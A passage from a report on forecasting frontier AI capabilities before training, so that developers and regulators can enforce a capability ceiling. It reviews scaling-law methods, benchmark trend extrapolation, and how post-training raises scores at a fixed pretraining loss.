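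The method fails if progress speeds up at model sizes larger than those used in the fit. Hu and colleagues found signs of this in eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same task, and that a different one takes over as the model grows. They checked this only by showing that a curve with two mechanisms fits the data better.

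If they are right, the error could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one mechanism in a small model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts and another in 0.0001%. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in model size halves the logarithm of the first success rate and quarters that of the second. In a model 100 times as large, the first mechanism would succeed 18% of the time and the second 42%. A forecaster who had tested only small models would have seen just the first mechanism and predicted 18%.

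PassUntil also measures only one trained model, which may have had an unlucky random seed, as some did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same effect in Pythia models that had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Only some seeds produced the ability at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. A developer should therefore sample from several small models trained with different seeds.

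### Grouping questions by difficulty

A benchmark's total score can hide trends in how models perform on its questions. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. As models grow, they solve more of the easy questions until the score levels off near 50%. A single curve fitted to the total scores at that point predicts that the score will stay there, but the next larger model may start solving the hard questions.

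Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, reduced this problem by forecasting groups of similar questions separately. The team, from ByteDance, had eight small models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters answer every question 100 times. An algorithm then grouped questions whose success rates rose with model size in a similar way. For each group, they fitted the curve

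accuracy = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c),

where C is compute, g is the score from guessing, a and b set how fast accuracy rises, and c allows it to level off below 100%. They discarded groups that showed no reliable upward trend, extrapolated the others, and used a further curve to convert the forecast for these questions into one for the whole benchmark.

The target was a model with 70 billion parameters, trained with 27 times the compute of the largest small model. Over eight benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 1.6 percentage points on average and 2.7 at worst, which is accurate for such a long extrapolation. Using the same small models to predict the loss first, and then the scores from the loss, gave errors of 5.3 points on average and 9.4 at worst. The extra testing takes little compute compared with training the small models.

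However, the last curve used Qwen2-72B, an existing model about as strong as the target, much as Meta's forecast used Llama 2. Without Qwen2-72B, the average error was 2.7 points and the largest was 5.0. The clusters also transferred less well to a mixture-of-experts model, where the average error was 3.1 points and the largest was 8.1.

A more serious limit is that the method can't use questions that no small model solves in 100 attempts. Xu and colleagues remove these questions before grouping the rest, because their success rates don't show when a larger model will start solving them. The last curve then relies on the removed questions keeping their usual relation to the others. This works if they make up a modest share of the benchmark, but not if the ceiling depends mainly on them.

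### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that with fine-tuning, scores start to rise in weaker models, and with more examples, in still weaker ones. A developer can fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, measure where scores start to rise for each amount, and extrapolate to where they would start to rise without fine-tuning.

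They fitted two formulas together:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which the score begins to rise. B is the score before that turning point, A is the slope after it, and k, α and C describe how E(D) changes with D. To predict the turning point without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

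Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the smallest model, which scored close to the floor on every task, and used the larger models to find the true turning points. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, their criterion for success, and some were much closer.

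A tolerance of 0.1 in the loss is generous because it allows a large difference in compute, which grows with model size. According to the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes about 4.5 times the compute for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, and about 32 times for Chinchilla itself.

The team then removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit to test how far ahead the method could predict. It still worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the turning point on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues say this is far less than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores, although that forecast covered only problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

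Training compute can grow by much more than a factor of four from one generation of models to the next. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and if GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, as Liu assumed, it used almost 70 times as much. To get a warning about GPT-4 with a fourfold lead in compute, OpenAI would first have had to train a model with about 17 times GPT-3's compute, and that model might already have had the ability in question.

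A developer could instead increase compute in fourfold steps and make a new forecast after each one. All the smaller models together would need only about a third of the final model's compute. With twofold steps, they would need about as much as the final model. But every forecast in the series would have to be right, and the developer would need time to train, fine-tune and test each model before starting the next.

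Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all the Llama 2 models scored below 0.2%. They predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they couldn't check the prediction.

For a capability ceiling, the turning point after fine-tuning may be more relevant than the one without it. Developers post-train the models they sell, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can fine-tune it on a dangerous task. But this test requires example solutions, often at least a few hundred, and none exist for a truly new ability. Fine-tuning may also help less with work that combines many skills. Snell and colleagues raise this doubt about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools.

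### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the next step of a good solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026) therefore replaces test accuracy with other measurements, called proxy metrics. The model reads a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model, and a program records what the model predicts next at each token. The model doesn't have to write an answer, and nobody has to grade one.

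The program calculates ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely predictions, where the token ranked, and how uncertain the prediction was. It averages each statistic in eight ways, for instance by giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the prediction was uncertain. This produces 80 proxy metrics from a single pass over the last 1,000 tokens of each solution.

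The paper tests them on a collection of models built for *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well small models predict the best training data. The collection contains 1,050 models trained on 25 text corpora, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each combination of corpus and model size. For each pair of corpora, *DataDecide* tested whether the small models could identify the one that produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. Comparing the scores of 150-million-parameter models gave the right answer about 80% of the time, while choosing at random would be right half the time.

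Smaller models' scores are much less useful, but their probabilities show some improvement. When Magnusson and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, predictions on two programming benchmarks improved from little better than chance to about 80% correct. The same change didn't help on two math benchmarks. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) used solutions from leading models to give more weight to the tokens that mattered for the task. Their method ranked datasets for reasoning ability with less than a hundredth of the compute needed by the best alternative they tested.

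The best of the 80 metrics was the share of the expert's tokens that were among the model's top five guesses, with common tokens weighted more heavily. With models of only 4 million parameters, which used about 1/100,000 of the target's compute, it identified the better corpus in over 85% of pairs. Matching this accuracy with ordinary test scores took more than a tenth of the target's compute, about 10,000 times as much.

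This result probably overstates somewhat how well the method works, because *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* chose the best metric after seeing how all 80 performed. No single metric was best in every experiment, and a developer would have to choose one before the large run. The target models were also small by current standards, and the ten benchmarks were multiple-choice. The paper also forecasts actual scores, but only from earlier to later checkpoints of the same run.

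### Why choosing a recipe is easier than predicting a score

To choose between two recipes, a developer only needs to know which one will give the better model. Suppose the large models will score 40% and 44%, but the forecasts are 25% and 28%. The developer will still pick the better recipe, because the method underestimates both models by a similar amount. But if the ceiling is 35%, the developer will wrongly conclude that both models will stay under it.

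Even choosing between two recipes can go wrong if one is better at small sizes and the other at large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends of different corpora cross. Extrapolating a separate curve for each recipe could in principle predict such crossings, but none of the eight extrapolation methods they tried beat ranking the recipes by their small models' results for the same compute.

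*Small-Scale Experiments* explains part of the difficulty. It fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near those sizes but diverged when extended to larger ones, because the small runs barely constrained estimates of the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. The ranking of two architectures also depended on this remaining loss. One appeared to eventually overtake the other if each had its own value, but not if both had the same one.

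Careful tuning also matters more for small models. The scaling law did not show up when only four combinations of settings were tried at each size, and an accurate one required 256 combinations. A developer that tunes its small models badly may therefore mistake the effect of poor settings for a lack of ability.

Ranking could still serve as an alarm for a capability ceiling. Before each large run, a developer could train small models with the old and new recipes and compare how well they follow expert solutions in a dangerous field. If the new recipe did clearly better, the developer would have reason to widen the safety margin or investigate further. But the developer couldn't tell from the comparison how close the finished model would come to the ceiling, and a larger model trained with the old recipe could exceed the ceiling without setting off the alarm.

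### Abilities a ceiling is likely to name

A ceiling may limit an ability such as carrying out a research project that would take a skilled person weeks. Counting rare successes can't work for the whole project. If it has 100 steps, like the attack on a server, a small model that gets each step right 70% of the time would need about 10¹⁶ attempts to have a 95% chance of finishing once. Grouping whole projects by difficulty also fails because every small model scores zero on all of them.

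Grading errors can also inflate the estimated success rate. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of its failures, 3,000 attempts will produce about 3 real successes and 30 false ones, making the estimate 11 times too high. Hu and colleagues had a mild form of this problem on Emoji Movie, so they removed films whose titles were common words, which a model could name by chance. Nobody could review thousands of attempts at a research result that takes experts days to check, and an automatic grader would have to be extremely reliable.

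Testers can divide a project into parts that have clear answers, such as reproducing an experiment, finding an error in a proof or exploiting one known security flaw. PassUntil and fine-tuning could both help forecast performance on these parts. But testers can't tell from those forecasts how well the finished system will choose a direction, notice that an approach has failed or keep track of its progress over weeks.

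Some researchers are trying to measure more of this before post-training. *APTBench* (2025) tests base models for skills they will later need as agents, using multiple-choice and text-completion questions made from records of successful agents. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, instead let base models attempt the tasks themselves. They give a model the first three steps of another model's attempt, check that these don't reveal the solution, and let it continue with up to 30 steps. Six open base models solved between 7% and 38% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

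This makes it possible to see where a model fails, for example because it never edits a file or doesn't test its changes. But the smallest of the six models had 9 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether models a thousand times smaller would do anything useful after three steps. The small models' training data also have to match those of the planned run. The success rate of one of Tencent's own models rose from 10% to 27% during the stage in which Qin and colleagues added records of agents at work and trained the model on longer texts. Small models trained without that stage would have been little help in predicting the increase.

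Base models with similar scores can also score very differently after post-training. Two that solved 34% and 38% of the problems went on to solve 49% and 74%. Qin and colleagues used different scaffolds before and after post-training, so these gains are approximate.

For long research tasks, proxy metrics look the most promising, because small models don't have to succeed and nobody has to grade their attempts. Experts could write detailed records of completed projects, including the abandoned ideas that published papers usually leave out. Developers could then measure whether larger models predicted these records better. But the May 2026 paper didn't test its metrics on agents' tasks, and a model may predict a researcher's next sentence well without being able to do the research. To set a ceiling from these measurements, developers would also need to know what metric value corresponds to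 a dangerous ability, which they could learn only from models that already have it.

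## Extrapolating from models that already exist

A regulator usually can't train a series of small models using the recipe for a planned run, because it has neither the recipe nor the computing capacity. But it can look up the scores of hundreds of released models and fit trends to them.

### Putting different model families on one scale

Companies use different training recipes, so two models trained with the same compute can score very differently. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, handled this by assuming that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few shared abilities.

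They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. Principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models, reduced the eight scores to three components. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to math and code, and the third mainly to programming. All three together accounted for about 97%.

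Within a family f, the components S rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family uses compute. For the first component, this line explained over 90% of the variation within each family. A second formula, shared by all families, connects the components to a harder task:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

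β sets how much each component counts towards the task. Because this formula doesn't depend on the model family, researchers can fit it to dozens of models, rather than the three to five in a typical family.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 larger models. The test included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Scores on these tasks followed a smooth S-curve, and the fit to the weaker models predicted where the curve would rise much more accurately than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions also held for models released over the next few months, including Llama 3.1 405B.

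They then predicted performance on two collections of tasks for AI agents, after leaving the best tenth of the models out of the fit. The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate, even though every model in the fit scored over 10 points lower. This is encouraging for predicting whether a model will exceed a ceiling on agents' abilities, but the test covered only two models on one collection and one on the other.

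The method also used GPT-4's scores on simple benchmarks to predict its scores on the harder tasks. A regulator can do the same for a finished model, but a planned model has no scores yet. Predicting its performance would require θ_f and ν_f for the new family, which only the developer can measure by training several models with the new recipe.

### Forecasting agents from release dates

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by forecasting the best score that any company would reach by a given date. It compared six methods. Each predicted the benchmark score from either training compute or release date, either directly or through an intermediate measure of general ability. The intermediate measure was either Ruan and colleagues' first component or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose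 the better of two models' answers.

The backtest split 38 models into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the leading models on six benchmarks, measured in percentage points as the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

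| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods, probably because it also reflects improvements in recipes. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

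Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings for their real forecasts, since companies no longer published their compute and nearly every leading model had a rating. The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts).

The low-elicitation version of the forecast assumes a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The high-elicitation version assumes the best published scaffold for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best one, a larger difference than any of the typical errors in the backtest.

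| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Central date for strong performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Strong performance means 90% with high elicitation on the first two benchmarks, and a score of 1 on RE-Bench.

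On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was probably a few points too optimistic, since Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score in April 2026, eight months before the forecast's central date and at the start of its interval. The interval for RE-Bench is nearly eight years wide, so it would be of little use for enforcing a ceiling. Checking the low-elicitation forecasts would require running the same simple scaffold on newer models.

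Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the new reasoning models, which were getting better at using long chains of thought.

### The best scores for a given amount of compute

A regulator may know how much compute a planned training run will use, because the developer has to report it or because someone has estimated it from the chips. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what the best post-trained models can do with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores from about 5,000 existing models and over 2,000 that they tested themselves, so about 98% of models should score below the curve at any amount of compute. This curve is better suited than an average to predicting whether a model will exceed a ceiling,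 because a ceiling is about the most capable models.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A shortfall of 2 points would mean that 4% of models exceeded the curve, twice the intended 2%.

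On math, the curve kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15% to 52%. A 13-billion-parameter limit meant to keep models from solving the hardest MATH problems would have failed.

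The tests also covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so they provide no evidence about a planned run larger than all previous ones. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of recipe could raise the curve at every level of compute, and that outsiders would notice only once new models exceeded the old curve too often.

### Trends that bent upwards

The simplest forecast extends the trend in the best score over time. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It rose from 132.3 in May 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate it would reach a ceiling such as 180 around September 2027, but at the pace before April 2024 it would take until about April 2029.

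METR's time horizons, which measure how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability, also began to grow faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figure, about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Shortening the doubling time from 210 days to 110 raises yearly growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold.

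In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, calls a forecast made in January 2026 much too conservative. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had become steeper. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

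The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the predicted date at which a model reaches a ceiling set in hours by more than four months.

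Equal percentage increases in the horizon don't reflect equal gains in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the fast growth since early 2025, because the leading horizon had already reached about an hour by then.

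### Whether the whole industry sped up

A regulator also needs to know whether a steeper trend applies to every company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later scores, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the scores best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several companies had begun to use more reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer at about the same time.

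Epoch's index scores from late 2025 suggest that OpenAI made this change first and that others followed within months.

| Company | Earlier model | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.8 | o1 (December 2024) | 142.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (February 2025) | 135.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.0 |

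Reinforcement learning may not account for all of each gain, since the companies could have made other improvements at the same time. But all three companies' models gained 7 to 13 points, which is hard to explain by something only one company did.

Three of Epoch's four measures accelerated, but the fourth, based on the unusual machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, rose at a constant rate. The three that accelerated mostly involve math and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. A steeper trend in those fields is therefore weak evidence about other abilities, such as persuasion.

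The causes of the 2026 acceleration are harder to separate. gw attributes the bend in OpenAI's loss curve to the company's own research backlog. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was smaller when the analysis included other companies' models, which suggests that part of the speed-up was specific to Anthropic. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

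*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises a company's total compute use by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but by 450% if it starts at half. The doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown wasn't yet visible.

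If the post is right, today's trend will eventually overestimate how capable new models will be. If AI assistance with research is driving the acceleration instead, even the steep trend will underestimate it.

### The record of recent forecasts

Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous. To measure how far ahead of expectations these abilities were, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the leading scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A regulator relying on this line would have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability in November 2026, but the model reached it by April.

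This result is about exploiting known flaws in software. Epoch had no benchmark that still separated the leading models at finding new flaws, so there was no trend to compare with. Companies using Mythos Preview found many more flaws than before, but they also spent much more on the search. The model found only one minor flaw in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

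Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that.

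Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends. Todd also underestimated how much progress a small gain on a hard benchmark represents. On an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%, and over three times as much as one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who looks only at the 2-point gain will expect the next gain to be small too.

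The largest surprise was in math. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a problem of that difficulty in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. Aaron Staley pointed out in a reply to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, that it was still 75%. Todd estimates that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But most of the errors in Todd's review were underestimates of AI's capabilities, which are the dangerous kind of error for a ceiling.

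### Why one planned run is harder to predict

The leading score in a given month is the best among several companies. If one company's run fails or falls behind, another company's model may take the lead, and the trend hardly changes. Suppose the index scores of five companies' best models vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 6 points above that average, with a standard deviation of 3.3. A forecast of the leading score can therefore be more precise than a forecast of any one company's score. In practice the advantage is smaller, because companies adopt each other's methods and buy the same chips.

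A trend over time also gives nearly the same forecast for all models released around the same time, however much their training runs differ. Between August 5 and 7, 2025, companies released GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-120b, whose index scores were 150.0, 143.8, 139.8 and 139.6. The difference between the first and the last is as large as the leading score's gain over eight or nine months. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models instead of only the leading ones, release date was the worst of their four predictors, with a typical error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute.

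A trend is least helpful for predicting the run that will set the next record, which is the run that matters most for a ceiling. Leading models can improve at a steady average pace even though single models jump well ahead of it, as Mythos Preview did. The size of such a jump depends on the recipe and on how much the developer decides to spend, which the developer knows but an outsider usually doesn't.

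Release dates also come too late, because a ceiling applies as soon as a model exists, and a company may test or use a model internally for months before releasing it. If the company never releases the model, the public trend will never include it. A regulator can still use the trend to estimate when some company might come close to the ceiling. Well before then, the regulator could require developers to report their planned compute and the forecasts based on their own small models.

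## Adding the gains from training after pretraining

Even if a developer forecasts its next model's pretraining loss exactly, it can misjudge the finished model's score on a capability index by 20 points. Training after pretraining differs between companies, and within one company from year to year, so equally good base models can become very different products.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

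In December 2026 Kaplan compared the losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The table's figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
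| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The losses are comparable only within a company. The AECI scores aren't strictly comparable across companies either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in their public ones.

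OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, although their losses differ by only 0.002. Losses that close suggest that OpenAI started from the same base model, or from very similar ones, and that nearly all of the gain came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would put them in the wrong order. The three Sonnets gained 10.5 points in eight months with no change in loss. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks can't explain the pattern, because o3 is also about 17 points above GPT-4o on the public index.

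These differences are much larger than the error in a good loss forecast. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, differ by 0.028 in loss and 10 points in AECI. If the loss explained the whole AECI difference, an error of 0.01 in the loss would change the predicted AECI by less than 4 points. A forecaster who knew o3's loss exactly but assumed GPT-4o's post-training would have predicted an AECI 22 points too low.

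The recent Claude models' scores follow their losses more closely. The loss fell by 0.013 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and the score rose by 9.5 points. The unreleased August model did score 1.6 points below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss, but that difference may just be measurement error. Loss seems to rank a company's models fairly well as long as the company doesn't change its post-training much.

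Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. Predicting whether a model will stay below a ceiling requires an upper bound.

### How much open models gain at a fixed loss

Kaplan picked these examples to make an argument. Ivanov instead took every reasoning model that had both a public ECI score and an available base model, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the machine. That left 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted

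ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The constant c is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It is estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so c is 52% of their yearly gain.

The fit has an R² of 0.90, so loss and release date together account for 90% of the variance in the scores. The typical remaining error is about a third of the spread of the scores (√0.10 ≈ 0.32). Ivanov calculated R² on the same models used in the fit, so the errors for new models would probably be larger.

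Ivanov got similar results from measuring the loss on code, web text or a mixture of other data, which is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's use of its own code. Restricting the sample to one company's models changed the result more, but 52% was within the error bars of every variation.

Ivanov's doubts about applying the figure to closed models are strongest if a limit on loss leaves post-training and longer thinking as the only ways to improve. Companies would then put more effort into both, and the gain at fixed loss could well exceed 6.9 points a year. The estimate also leaves out the one-time gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model, because the sample contains only reasoning models. The Sonnets' gain, which included that change, was about 16 points a year.

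Using last year's relation between loss and score makes a forecast roughly 6.9 points too low for a model with this year's post-training. If the forecast is 175, the better estimate is about 182, and a developer with a ceiling of 180 shouldn't start the run.

### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

A developer could add the gain from post-training to its forecast if reinforcement learning followed a formula as reliably as pretraining does. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for one in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one chip.) They settled on an S-shaped curve:

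R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share before it. A is the success rate the recipe would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A is the recipe's limit, while B and C_mid describe its efficiency. An efficient recipe can still have a low limit. In this invented example, both recipes start at 20% and have a B of 1. The faster recipe has a limit of 50% and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the slower one has a limit of 65% and a C_mid of 8,000 GPU-hours.

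| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35% | 29% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 35% |
| 16,000 | 47% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 62% |

A developer that compared the recipes after 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast one, and might also conclude that no model trained this way will pass 50%. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals among real recipes. Some choices, such as the order in which the model sees the problems, mainly changed efficiency, while others changed the limit. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers, a seemingly minor technical change, raised the limit from 52% to 61%.

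Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and math problems whose answers a computer can check. Every 100 training steps, the team had the model attempt each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The measured success rates stayed close to the extended curve. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger mixture-of-experts model, and it stayed accurate up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

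These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate by factors of only two and about three, while OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss over a factor of 10,000. They were also made from the early part of the same run. The formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, so a developer that hasn't trained the base model yet has no data to fit it to. The developer could fit the formula to a smaller model, but the limit changes with model size. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, the larger model in these experiments overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer answers also raised the limit but slowed progress at the start.

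Early data can also leave the limit almost undetermined. While C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula reduces to

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B,

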